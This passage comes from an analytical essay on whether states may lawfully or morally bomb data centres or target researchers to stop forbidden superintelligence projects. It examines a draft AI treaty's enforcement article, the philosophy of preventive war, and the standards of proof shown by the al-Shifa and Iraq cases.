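Six months later, in September 2026, a Russian drone hit a data centre in a business district of Kyiv and killed four people in the area. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reports that Russia said Ukrainian military intelligence used the site. Russia's defence ministry gave a similar reason for hitting two more in Kyiv, saying they processed and transmitted data for the Ukrainian army (quoted in *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command*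 (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). The campaign left about 100,000 Ukrainian households without internet.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that people depend on this infrastructure for missile warnings and that it "is not a military target". A site the army uses can be a military objective even if civilians also depend on it. But the warnings matter a great deal to proportionality, because people who miss one may die.

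In October Ukrainian drones struck three of the six large data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's main internet company, and another site linked to Sberbank, its largest bank. Taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors failed, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026). Kyiv called the strikes retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Politico reported that they were also meant to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, according to a summary in Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. An unnamed senior official told Politico that Ukraine had wanted to show it could respond in kind.

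Retaliation is not a legal defence. Russia and Ukraine both belong to Additional Protocol I, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so each Ukrainian strike needs its own evidence of military use. The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with advanced American chips, but that does not show that an army was using them. Mint describes the Sberbank site as still under construction. If so, its use at the time could hardly have made it a military target, and Ukraine would need evidence that Russia planned to use it for military purposes.

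Russia's stated reason fits the legal test better than retaliation does, but a claim of military use needs evidence to support it. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Politico that the attacks on data centres probably broke the law.

### The civilian laboratory

In all these cases the lawyers mainly asked whether an army was using the building. A forbidden AI project might have no connection with any army. For example, a company with no military contracts might secretly train an ASI to discover medicines, without its government's knowledge.

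The laboratory fails the first condition because it contributes nothing to military action. It fails the second because preventing human extinction, though an immense benefit, would not be an advantage over an enemy's armed forces. The laboratory is therefore a civilian object, so the question of proportionality does not arise, and deliberately bombing it would be a war crime even if the attacker had a valid right to use force.

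Attacks on nuclear programmes are a poor guide to the law on data centres, because a bomb programme makes a weapon for the state's forces. A government that built ASI to disarm its rivals would be doing something similar, and its data centre could qualify as a military objective because of its intended use, if the attacker had good evidence of the plan. The gap in the law therefore protects developers with peaceful intentions, who may be just as dangerous.

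One way to close the gap is to read "purpose" broadly. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two professors at West Point, the American military academy, argues that data centres may qualify before any army uses them because of what their equipment can do, such as run battlefield simulations. A finished ASI could do that and much more, and its government might well take it over in a war. But the same reasoning would expose almost every large data centre in a country at war to attack, including the attacker's own. Schmitt's requirement of reliable evidence rules out this broad reading, and even *Dual-Purpose Objects* requires a definite military advantage.

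A treaty could instead declare AI data centres to be military facilities, an option that Scher and colleagues mention in their notes. The label alone would not change much, since an object's legal status depends on its contribution to military action. Putting the sites under military control and giving them military work would change their status, but every registered data centre could then become a target in an unrelated war. The MIRI draft's register of chip clusters would also give an enemy a list of targets.

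The United States defines military objectives more widely, to include objects that help to sustain a war economically. Most states reject this definition, because nearly every productive business supports the economy that pays for the army. American aircraft bombed alleged Taliban drug laboratories in western Afghanistan in May 2019, and the UN mission there concluded that making drugs to fund an armed group did not turn the laboratories into military objectives. The United States disagreed. Even the American definition would not cover a medical AI company in a country that was not at war.

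States could also adopt a new rule making certain forbidden facilities lawful targets. This would be the most honest solution, but the International Court of Justice calls the distinction between civilian and military targets a "cardinal principle" of the law, and a small group of states could not change it for everyone. Other governments would soon propose exceptions, perhaps for drug factories or laboratories that study dangerous viruses. Security Council authorisation would not make forbidden facilities lawful targets either, because lawyers generally read its resolutions as leaving the law of armed conflict in force.

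The most promising approach is to stop the project without an attack, which in law means an act of violence. The host's police could switch off the machines, with foreign help if the host asked for it, or the treaty body could use remote locks if the chips had them. Corrupting the training run might also fall short of an attack, although lawyers disagree about whether data is an object and whether disabling a machine counts as damaging it. But all these methods need the host's cooperation, suitable hardware or a way into the network. If none were available, a state that bombed the laboratory would have to admit that it was breaking the law and defend the decision on other grounds.

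### "Subject to mission requirements"

Article XII does not require the targets of a protective action to be military objectives. Its rule on civilian harm also differs from the general law.

| | Article XII | Law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing civilian harm | "Wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" | All feasible precautions |
| Benefit that can justify the harm | Preventing ASI | Military advantage only |
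| If the mission cannot succeed without excessive harm | Unclear | The attacker must call it off |
| Loss of essential services | Counts | Counts if it foreseeably causes physical harm; otherwise disputed |

"Wherever practical" is close to the legal standard, since "feasible" also allows for the success of the operation. The problem is the reference to "mission requirements" that follows. Suppose a training run will finish this evening, and the only way to stop it is to bomb the building at noon with 300 people inside. Waiting for nightfall is not feasible, so the attacker may have no precaution left to take. Under the general law, the attacker would still have to call off the raid if the expected deaths were excessive. Article XII also says actions must be proportionate, but an attacker could argue that "mission requirements" override that requirement.

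The draft is stricter about essential services than the general law is. If an attacker disabled a country's payment system, the article would expressly cover the harm, even if nobody was injured.

Scher and colleagues chose not to require data centres to be far from cities, partly because they expect that states could shut the centres down "without much collateral damage". The events of 2026 make that look optimistic. Another of their rules, meant to make inspections easier, would have parties avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computers. A strike on an AI site would then destroy fewer unrelated services, but it could still cut off a hospital that relied on a permitted AI model running there.

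The article would avoid most of these problems if it replaced "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" with a duty to obey the law of armed conflict and kept the reference to essential services. It could also require new AI sites to be built away from housing. The new wording would not make the civilian laboratory a lawful target, but the article would no longer appear to excuse harm that the law forbids.

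### May states target the researchers?

Bombing a data centre leaves the developers' knowledge intact, so an attacker may be tempted to kill the people who have it. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four scientists linked to Iran's nuclear programme, and in 2020 an ambush killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western officials regarded as the former head of Iran's weapons effort. Iran blamed Israel for these killings. In June 2025, Israel killed more Iranian nuclear scientists, several of them at home, where relatives and neighbours died too.

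Whether a state can lawfully kill a scientist depends first on whether there is an armed conflict. Outside one, human rights law lets a state kill only to stop an immediate threat to life, and a scientist driving to work poses no such threat. The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists from 2010 to 2012 are therefore very hard to defend.

In an armed conflict, members of the armed forces are lawful targets even if they work in a laboratory. Fakhrizadeh was reportedly an officer in the Revolutionary Guards, so in a war his scientific work would not have protected him. Civilian scientists are protected unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only for as long as they do so. Under guidance that the ICRC published in 2009, an act is direct participation if it meets three conditions:

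- it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people and objects protected from attack;
- it causes that harm directly, in a single step;
- the person means it to help one side in the conflict against the other.

Designing a weapon normally fails the second condition, because other people must still build and fire it. According to the guidance, some experts doubted this for scientists whose knowledge could decide a war, such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. Their view is the best legal argument for Israel's killings of civilian scientists in 2025, but it was not the prevailing opinion. Relying on it would also require evidence about each person, since working in a nuclear programme does not make someone indispensable to building a bomb.

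*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, leaves open a similar question about the staff of data centres that serve armed forces. A technician who keeps the cooling system running is far removed from any attack, while an engineer who adjusts targeting software during an operation is much closer to taking part in it.

A researcher at the medical AI company has stronger protection than Iran's nuclear scientists did. She is not designing a weapon or helping either side in a war, so her work fails the third condition as well as the second. Even if her workplace became a lawful target, she would remain a civilian. The attacker would have to count her likely death as civilian harm and could not lawfully target her at home.

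Article XII's list of measures is open-ended, which could leave doubt about whether it permits attacks on researchers. A sentence forbidding such attacks would remove that doubt, and governments could still arrest researchers who broke national laws against building ASI.

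## Is it morally right to attack before harm is done?

A government that bombed a civilian AI laboratory would normally be breaking the law, but an illegal act can still be morally right. The moral case for preventive force usually runs as follows:

1. A project will probably cause grave and unjust harm.
2. If others wait, they will be unable to stop it, or will have to pay a much higher price.
3. Peaceful means have failed or would fail.
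4. Force would avert the harm and do much less harm itself.
5. Therefore others may use force.

The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan observes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that many people find a version of this argument intuitive. He supports it with an example in which an illness will paralyse you next week, and an old enemy has written a detailed plan to kill you while you are helpless. The police think you are deluded, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill your enemy now if nothing else would save you, although no attack is imminent.

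He argues that all defence is preventive, because nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. An attack under way is good evidence that harm will follow, but the attacker may still lose his nerve or collapse. If imminence matters only as evidence, other strong evidence could replace it.

### Could every state use the same rule?

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer allowed a state to strike first against a "sufficient threat", meaning that an enemy intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and that waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel met this test when it attacked Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. He rejected preventive war, partly because accepting it would encourage governments to start wars that they wrongly believed, or merely claimed,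 were necessary. In 2002 he conceded that weapons of mass destruction had perhaps narrowed the gap between preventive war and the first strikes he allowed.

Walzer's test requires an intent to injure. A government that sought ASI to disarm its rivals could meet it, but a developer that wanted to cure diseases could not, however dangerous its work.

David Luban, an American legal philosopher, concludes that if every state could invoke a general permission for preventive war, wars would become too frequent and too routine. He would accept a narrower rule allowing it against rogue states, meaning violent governments that are building up the means to attack. In a Russian translation of part of his 2004 article (Luban, 2016), he excludes threats to a country's hopes of higher living standards and threats whose gravity is unconnected with the target's deliberate actions.

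If a state could destroy any foreign project it sincerely considered catastrophic, it could bomb another country's airfields to stop planes from spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It would only have to sincerely believe that the spraying would ruin the rains that feed its people. A rule that covered only AI training above a published limit would not allow this, which meets part of Luban's concern. But the government worried about its rains would ask why only AI deserved an exception.

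It is unclear whether Luban's own narrow rule could cover ASI, because a developer trains its model deliberately but does not mean to create a danger. A project in a peaceful democracy would fall outside the rule anyway, because its host would not be a rogue state.

David Rodin, a philosopher of war, makes two objections to preventive force in "The Problem with Prevention" (2007). The first is that governments know too little about the results of war to justify force on the grounds that it will produce better results. The second is that self-defence justifies force only against people who are already doing something wrong, and the targets of preventive force usually are not.

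Iraq's secret weapons programme grew after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, which supports the first objection. MIRI's researchers could reply that nobody can predict the results of building ASI either, and that the developer is the one choosing to take the risk. This is a good reason to make the developer prove that its project is safe, and to demand that it stop until it has, but it does not show that bombing the project would do more good than harm.

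### What makes someone liable to attack?

Rodin's second objection concerns justice, and McMahan takes it seriously. A person is liable to attack if something they have done means that using force against them would not wrong them. McMahan imagines a five-year-old whose genes make him more than 99% likely to become a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. Locking the child away to protect others might be permissible. But he has done nothing wrong, so it would be an injustice, much like quarantining someone who carries a disease, and society would owe him compensation.

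The enemy with the written plan is different because he chose to threaten a life. McMahan thinks even a firm intention to kill could make someone liable, if others could know about it.

A smaller wrong can also make someone liable to force used to prevent a greater danger. In another of McMahan's cases, a violent husband will hold his wife captive for two days until he goes abroad, and she reasonably fears that he will kill her before he leaves. The captivity alone would not justify killing him, but the captivity and the threat to her life together might. The smaller wrong has to help create the danger and be evidence of it, so cheating on his taxes, for example, would not count.

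This reasoning fits a secret breach of an AI treaty quite well. A member that hides a large chip cluster has broken a promise, and the hidden chips both make ASI more likely and suggest that the member is trying to build it. McMahan argues much the same about Iraq, which would have been violating its ceasefire terms if it had possessed banned weapons in 2003. A non-member that trains a large model openly has broken no promise, so an attacker would have to point to some other wrong, such as recklessly endangering others.

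Even so, McMahan concludes that preventive war is very rarely justified. A government's actions are hard for outsiders to predict because many officials with conflicting aims shape them. The war would mostly kill soldiers who knew nothing of their leaders' plans, including some who would have left the army before any attack took place. Volunteers might share a little responsibility because they chose to enlist, but conscripts would have even less.

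Destroying hardware is easier to justify than attacking an army, because the attacker does not need to kill anyone. McMahan sees a very strong case for the Osirak raid partly for this reason. The raid killed eleven people, although McMahan writes that it caused no casualties because Israel attacked on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away. He also assumes that Iraq meant to use the reactor for a bomb, which Braut-Hegghammer's later research puts in doubt. The moral difference between attacking a machine and attacking an army remains, but even a precise raid can kill people who are not liable to be killed.

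### A dangerous project that intends no harm

Suppose a country outside the treaty is training an AI system to discover medicines. Its leaders have paid for extensive safety work and sincerely believe the system is safe. Many foreign experts have warned them that it could kill everyone, and the leaders listened but disagreed. Another government can destroy the data centre before training ends.

Philosophers use the term "innocent threat" for someone who endangers others through no fault of their own. Robert Nozick gave the standard example in 1974. A man thrown down a well will crush the person at the bottom unless that person destroys him with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that the person at the bottom may fire, because the falling man will otherwise violate their right not to be killed, even though he is not to blame. Michael Otsuka replied in 1994 that the falling man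 is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander, and that people may not kill bystanders to save themselves.

The leaders in the example are more responsible than the falling man, because they chose to run the project. They are closer to the careful driver in a 2005 article by McMahan. The driver maintains his car and watches the road, but a freak accident sends the car towards a pedestrian. McMahan considers him liable to defensive force because he chose an activity he knew carried a small risk to others. Many people find that harsh. The leaders have a weaker excuse than the driver, since experts told them the risk was large and it extends to everyone alive. Their sincerity makes them less blameworthy, but they remain responsible for taking the risk.

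The people whom a strike might harm differ greatly in their responsibility.

| Group | Part in the project | Liability to force |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Ordered it after hearing the warnings | Highest |
| Engineers | Built it, and understand the risks best | Considerable for senior staff, low for junior staff |
| Guards | Protect a building whose purpose they may not know | Very low |
| Neighbours | None | None |

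A strike could easily kill the wrong people. The leaders work somewhere else, and a night raid that spared most of the engineers would still hit the guards. If the host country retaliated and a war followed, most of the dead would have no connection to the project.

The attacker could answer that it was aiming at the chips, and in many ethical traditions it is less wrong to cause deaths one foresees but does not intend than to cause deaths one intends. But the leaders' recklessness does not make a guard liable, so the attacker would need a separate justification for his death.

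A note to the draft by Scher and colleagues suggests that states might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". The engineers in the example would not fit that description, because they think they are helping.

A near-certain catastrophe might justify killing innocent guards to save everyone else, but uncertainty makes their deaths much harder to justify. If each prohibited system had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, about nine in ten successful strikes would kill people to stop a catastrophe that would not have happened. Attacking may still save more lives in expectation, but that does not make the guards any more liable to be killed.

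Uncertainty excuses the leaders less than it excuses their employees. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he endangered, and leaders who impose a 10% risk of extinction on the world have done something far worse, even if their system turns out to be harmless. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to prefer measures against the project and its leaders, such as freezing their assets or interrupting the training run, to measures that kill their employees.

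The attacker may also be sincere but mistaken. If the system is safe, the foreign pilots are a threat to innocent people, and the host could reasonably claim a right to shoot them down. Because good intentions cannot settle which side may use force, much depends on how each side reached its beliefs and whether it let others check them.

McMahan's account of quarantine implies that the attacker would owe compensation to the people it harmed who were not liable, even if the attack was justified. Article XII does not provide for compensation. A duty to pay would help the victims and give governments a reason to be more careful.

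### Does limited force need its own standard?

Philosophers developed most of these arguments with wars in mind, and a raid on one building is much smaller. In a 2006 preface to his book, Walzer suggested that force short of war, such as the no-fly zones over Iraq in the 1990s, needed its own theory. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun (2013) tried to supply one in "From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim". The Latin terms refer to the ethics of resorting to war and to lesser force, respectively.

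Brunstetter and Braun argue that limited force is usually less destructive and more predictable than war, so a state may use it in response to lesser wrongs and before war has become the last resort. But they also require that the action be unlikely to escalate into war.

Under this standard, sabotaging a training run should need much less justification than an invasion, because it might injure nobody. The standard would count heavily against bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, even in a small raid.

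Helen Frowe, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, replied in 2016 that the new standard is redundant, because ordinary proportionality already means that a smaller use of force needs a smaller justification. Other critics fear that a lower standard would make force too easy to use, because a government that would hesitate to start a war might approve one raid after another. American drone strikes in Pakistan rose from about ten between 2004 and 2007 to more than 100 in 2010 alone.

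Iran's experience further supports the critics. Each attack failed to settle the dispute, and the next one was larger, though Stuxnet did not necessarily lead to the bombing of 2025 or the war of 2026. A separate standard for limited force is worth having if it makes governments take escalation more seriously, but it would be dangerous if they used it mainly as permission to attack over lesser wrongs.

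### Yudkowsky's case for air strikes

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in TIME that this was far too little. He expected that anyone who built a superhuman AI under present conditions would kill every person on Earth. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the ban.

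Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the nuclear war his own policy might cause. This describes his priorities fairly, since he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But some critics also claimed, wrongly, that he had proposed nuclear strikes. In a note two days after his own article, he explained that the attack would use conventional weapons and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He would accept the risk that the target might retaliate with nuclear weapons. The target would bear much of the blame for doing so, but the attacker would still have knowingly exposed millions of people to the danger.

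Yudkowsky conceded that an alliance prepared to strike a non-member would be "extraordinary", and offered Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent. A reader commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum copy of the article, replied that the raid was unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it. The reader approved of Israel's decision but thought an agreement to bomb non-members would be inflammatory and set a bad precedent. The reader added that nuclear weapons had spread less than many experts feared, without any such agreement.

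In another note, Yudkowsky argued that people who call for a law should be honest that it rests on force. He added that threatening force and never having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it. If he is right, supporters of Article XII have to show that carrying out the threat would be justified, even if they expect the threat to work.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he condemned such attacks and argued that they could not stop ASI, because other companies would buy the chips and other researchers would make the discoveries. He described lawful force as predictable and avoidable, and said it comes from a short list of known sources.

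His example is a North Korean data centre built with stolen chips. He argues that the United States and China should tell North Korea plainly that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts the site down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he does not think that possibility should prevent the strike.

A clear warning matters morally because it gives the target a chance to avoid the attack, and leaders who ignore it bear more responsibility for what follows. But a warning does not justify an unjust demand, such as a protection racket's demand for money. One reader of the essay questioned whether states are always the more predictable source of force, since Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules that the king was breaking.

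Article XII only partly meets Yudkowsky's standard. A government can usually avoid attack by obeying published limits, but those limits can change overnight, and every member may act on its own reading of the evidence. If a hundred countries joined, a developer would have to predict how each of a hundred possible attackers would act. Requiring a collective decision before a strike would bring the article much closer to his description of lawful force.

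The argument in TIME also depends on Yudkowsky's near-certainty that ASI would kill everyone. Someone who put the risk at 10% could still support a ban, but would find it much harder to justify risking a nuclear war over one data centre.

### Would a ban treat states fairly?

The nuclear regime applies different rules to different countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its five nuclear-armed members to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, but more than fifty years after it took effect, they all still have their weapons. Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. The United States and Israel, which both have nuclear weapons, have bombed Iran to stop it getting them.

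McMahan describes a similar complaint about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American government cited Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggressive war and its hostile rhetoric. Critics observed that all three charges also applied to the United States. A government that proposes conditions for a just attack should be willing to have them applied to itself.

Unfair enforcement is not necessarily wrong. If another nuclear-armed state would make nuclear war more likely, stopping a country from getting nuclear weapons could benefit everyone, even if the enforcers were hypocrites. But hypocrisy makes it harder for them to claim that the target did wrong by wanting the weapon. It also gives the target's citizens a good reason to support their government's defiance.

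The central rule in MIRI's draft is fairer, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead in AI as a drawback of their plan. Exempting either country would also make little sense if they are right that an ASI could kill its builders along with everyone else.

The draft is less equal in other ways, especially in the November version:

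- The council, initially just the United States and China, could amend the agreement without asking the other members. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, any member could block an amendment.
- American and Chinese officials would interview other countries' researchers and supply auditors for high-risk organisations. The website's version gives both jobs to the treaty's own agency.
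- Countries that trained powerful models before the ban could apparently keep using them, while latecomers could not train their own. Most of those models are American or Chinese.

Powerful countries are also harder to punish. Yudkowsky would enforce the ban against a nuclear-armed state as readily as against any other, which is fairer but much more dangerous. A coalition that spared nuclear powers would avoid that danger for a while but would teach every other government that nuclear weapons offer protection.

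These inequalities affect the strength of a country's duty to obey. A government with a vote on amendments and guaranteed access to permitted AI would have less cause to complain about enforcement than one with neither. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage countries to join. A government that received an unfair deal would be entitled to a better one, but it would still have no right to risk the lives of people in every other country.

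## What proof is needed, and who should judge it?

Every argument for a protective action depends on the attacker having its facts right. The United States could not prove its case for bombing a factory in Sudan in 1998, and it was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. An American official quoted in The Independent said his government knew "with high confidence" that the factory made an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. He added that his government had seen no commercial products from the plant.

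The only hard evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the factory. It tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that the sample supposedly dated from two months before the attack, and that officials released few other details. Human Rights Watch (1998) objected that the sample showed only that EMPTA had been present months earlier, not what the factory was doing when the missiles hit.

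New evidence soon weakened the official account. The factory belonged to a private businessman and made much of Sudan's medicine. His lawyers hired an American chemist, Thomas Tullius, to arrange new tests. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, reports that samples from 13 locations contained neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product. One location was an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole plant. The owner had a stake in the results, but several leading laboratories did the testing.

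The suspicion had some basis. According to the New York Review of Books, later court testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, partly corroborated the claim that the group was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. But it did not support the claim about the al-Shifa factory itself. In 2004 the American commission on the September 11 attacks reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment of the factory.

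Even a sound soil test would not have proved the claim. The EMPTA also had to come from the factory, the factory had to be making it for VX, and al-Qaeda had to be involved. If each of these was 80% likely given those before it, the whole claim was only about 51% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

No impartial body examined the American evidence. Sudan asked the Security Council for an investigation, but the United States opposed one and the Council did not send a team. The factory's owner sued in American courts, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case because it considered the decision to attack a political question.

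### Iraq, 2003

In January 2002 President Bush promised that he would not "wait on events, while dangers gather". He later justified the invasion of Iraq as necessary to keep Saddam Hussein from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, as The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) recounts. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies had jointly concluded that Iraq already had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear question.

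Much of the evidence was poor. The CIA thought aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, while experts at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from a defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom American analysts had not been able to question. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. Documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries.

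After the invasion, official American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraqi weapons. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the government's published dossier had left out important warnings about how thin the intelligence was.

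The international inspectors did much better. On 7 March 2003, little more than three months after returning to Iraq, the IAEA told the Security Council it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. It also said the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and the Niger documents were fake. The UN's chemical and biological inspectors had found no stockpiles either, though their head, Hans Blix, wanted several more months to settle the remaining questions.

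Iraq's obstruction had made the accusations easier to believe. The American investigators later concluded that Saddam had been deliberately vague, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. A host that turns inspectors away from a data centre may likewise be hiding military secrets, or how little capability it has.

Curveball's case is a particular warning for the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, because he was seeking asylum when he told his story and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers. Its notes also consider paying them. Protecting insiders is sensible because they may be the only source on a hidden project, but these incentives also reward people who invent stories. A tip from someone who stands to gain should lead to an inspection rather than an air strike.

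### What "credible evidence" would allow

Article XII requires "credible evidence" before a member may act. In ordinary legal usage, evidence is credible if a reasonable person could believe it, even if it doesn't show that the accusation is probably true. The al-Shifa soil sample would have met this standard, and so would Curveball's story before it was checked.

Article X of the draft sets the condition for a challenge inspection in almost the same words, "credible information", so a member would need about as much proof to bomb a building as to request an inspection of it.

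Courts and scholars have proposed stricter standards for accusing a state of serious wrongdoing.

| Standard | What the accuser must show |
|---|---|
| Credible evidence | The accusation is believable |
| Balance of probabilities | The accusation is more likely true than false |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The accusation is very likely true |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative explanation remains |

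Lawyers rarely put numbers on these standards. In a 1982 survey, American federal judges on average put clear and convincing evidence at about 75% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90%.

Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American international lawyer, argued in 2002 that a state should have clear and convincing evidence before it uses force in self-defence. The International Court of Justice has not settled on one standard of proof, but it has required strong evidence. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. In the oil platforms case, the United States showed that mines from the area where its warship was damaged had serial numbers matching mines found on an Iranian vessel. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

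However, a government facing a secret training run may have only days to weigh evidence that a judge could consider for years. If the developer hides its work well, outsiders may be unable to prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt. The standard of proof should therefore rise with the harm a mistake would do. Believable evidence is enough for an inspection, because an innocent host loses little. Interrupting a training run should require showing that a breach is more likely than not, and an attack that could kill people should require clear and convincing evidence.

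### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty body monitors 1,000 sites and 5 of them are in breach. A test, perhaps based on electricity use, catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites.

- Guilty sites flagged: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 on average.
- Innocent sites flagged: 995 × 0.05 = about 50.
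- Share of flagged sites that are guilty: 4.5 ÷ 54 = about 8%.

A coalition that bombed every site the test flagged would hit about eleven innocent sites for each guilty one. A minister who hears that the test is "90% accurate" might wrongly think a flagged site is 90% likely to be guilty.

A second test changes the result a great deal if it is as good as the first and their errors are independent. The treaty body applies it only to the sites already flagged, and could apply a third test in the same way.

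| Tests failed | Sites still under suspicion | Share that are guilty | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54 | 8% | 0.5 of 5 |
| Two | 6.5 | 62% | About 1 of 5 |
| Three | 3.8 | 97% | 1.4 of 5 |

Two tests would meet the balance of probabilities but not the judges' figure for clear and convincing evidence. Three tests would meet both standards but would also let more violators escape.

It is difficult to make the second test independent of the first. Suppose half the innocent sites that failed the first test did so for a reason that will also make them fail the second, such as a legitimate workload that looks like training. About 26 innocent sites would then fail both tests, and only 13% of the sites still under suspicion would be guilty. American agencies had many reports about Iraq's mobile laboratories, but most came from one source, Curveball. A second electricity reading adds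 little to the first. Records of chip sales, a witness from inside the project and a visit to the site would add more, because each could be wrong for different reasons.

How much a failed test proves also depends on the share of sites already in breach. If a government has been caught cheating before and half of its ten sites are in breach, a site that fails one test is about 95% likely to be in breach. An accuser can fairly take past cheating into account, but it needs evidence for the share it assumes. Before the 2003 war, analysts took every ambiguous Iraqi purchase as a sign of new weapons because Iraq had had such weapons in the past.

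MIRI's drafters could reply that one missed breach might kill everyone, so a coalition should tolerate many false alarms. That risk is a strong reason to investigate all 54 sites, but it does little to justify bombing them while inspection remains possible. The draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors would need almost three years to visit all the sites if they were in the same country. Raising that limit would do more to catch violators than lowering the standard of proof for an attack.

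### Approval before or review after

An agreement could require a collective decision before any strike, so that someone other than the attacker sees the evidence while a mistake can still be avoided. If the United States had needed outside approval to bomb al-Shifa, another government could have asked for a second soil sample. The Security Council's refusal to approve the 2003 invasion of Iraq looked right once it became clear that the weapons did not exist. But a vote takes time, a leak might warn the target, and a powerful ally of the target can block action even when the evidence is good.

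Article XII instead lets a member act first and has the executive council review the action later. This is the fastest arrangement, and the prospect of a review might make a government more careful. But a review cannot undo deaths, and the attack may destroy the computer logs that would show whether the accusation was true. An attacker that has killed innocent people also has a strong reason to obstruct the reviewers.

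The third design requires approval beforehand except in an emergency. American surveillance law works this way. The attorney general can order an emergency wiretap on a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A wiretap is much easier to end than an air strike is to undo, so an AI agreement would need a narrower exception. It could require that:

- the head of the treaty's technical staff confirms that the project would finish before the council could decide;
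- the attacker first lodges its evidence in a sealed file, so that it cannot invent a better case afterwards;
- the attacker uses measures that others can reverse, such as cutting off power or interrupting the run.

This design would be the best of the three if the agreement kept the exception that narrow. It would still fail against a fast project that only bombing could interrupt. An agreement that extended the exception to bombing should at least require clear and convincing evidence from independent sources, including confirmation by the technical staff.

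### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

Later review has little effect if a powerful state can ignore the result. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to solve this problem after the invasion of Iraq. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, propose that states wanting to use preventive force should accept the consequences of being wrong before they act:

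1. They sign a contract with a diverse group of states, which is a condition of getting authorisation.
2. They present their evidence to the Security Council and agree to a later evaluation by an impartial body.
3. After the action, that body checks whether what each side said beforehand was accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
4. Depending on its findings, the states that attacked or the states that opposed the attack face sanctions.
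5. If the Council blocks the action, the states may take their case to a coalition of democracies with similar checks.

The scheme is unusual because it would also penalize opponents who turn out to be wrong. At present, a permanent member that uses its veto to protect a guilty ally loses nothing. Under the scheme, it would have to consider that the accusation might prove correct. Had the scheme existed in 2003, the United States and Britain would have faced penalties when nobody found the weapons in Iraq, and France's opposition would have been vindicated.

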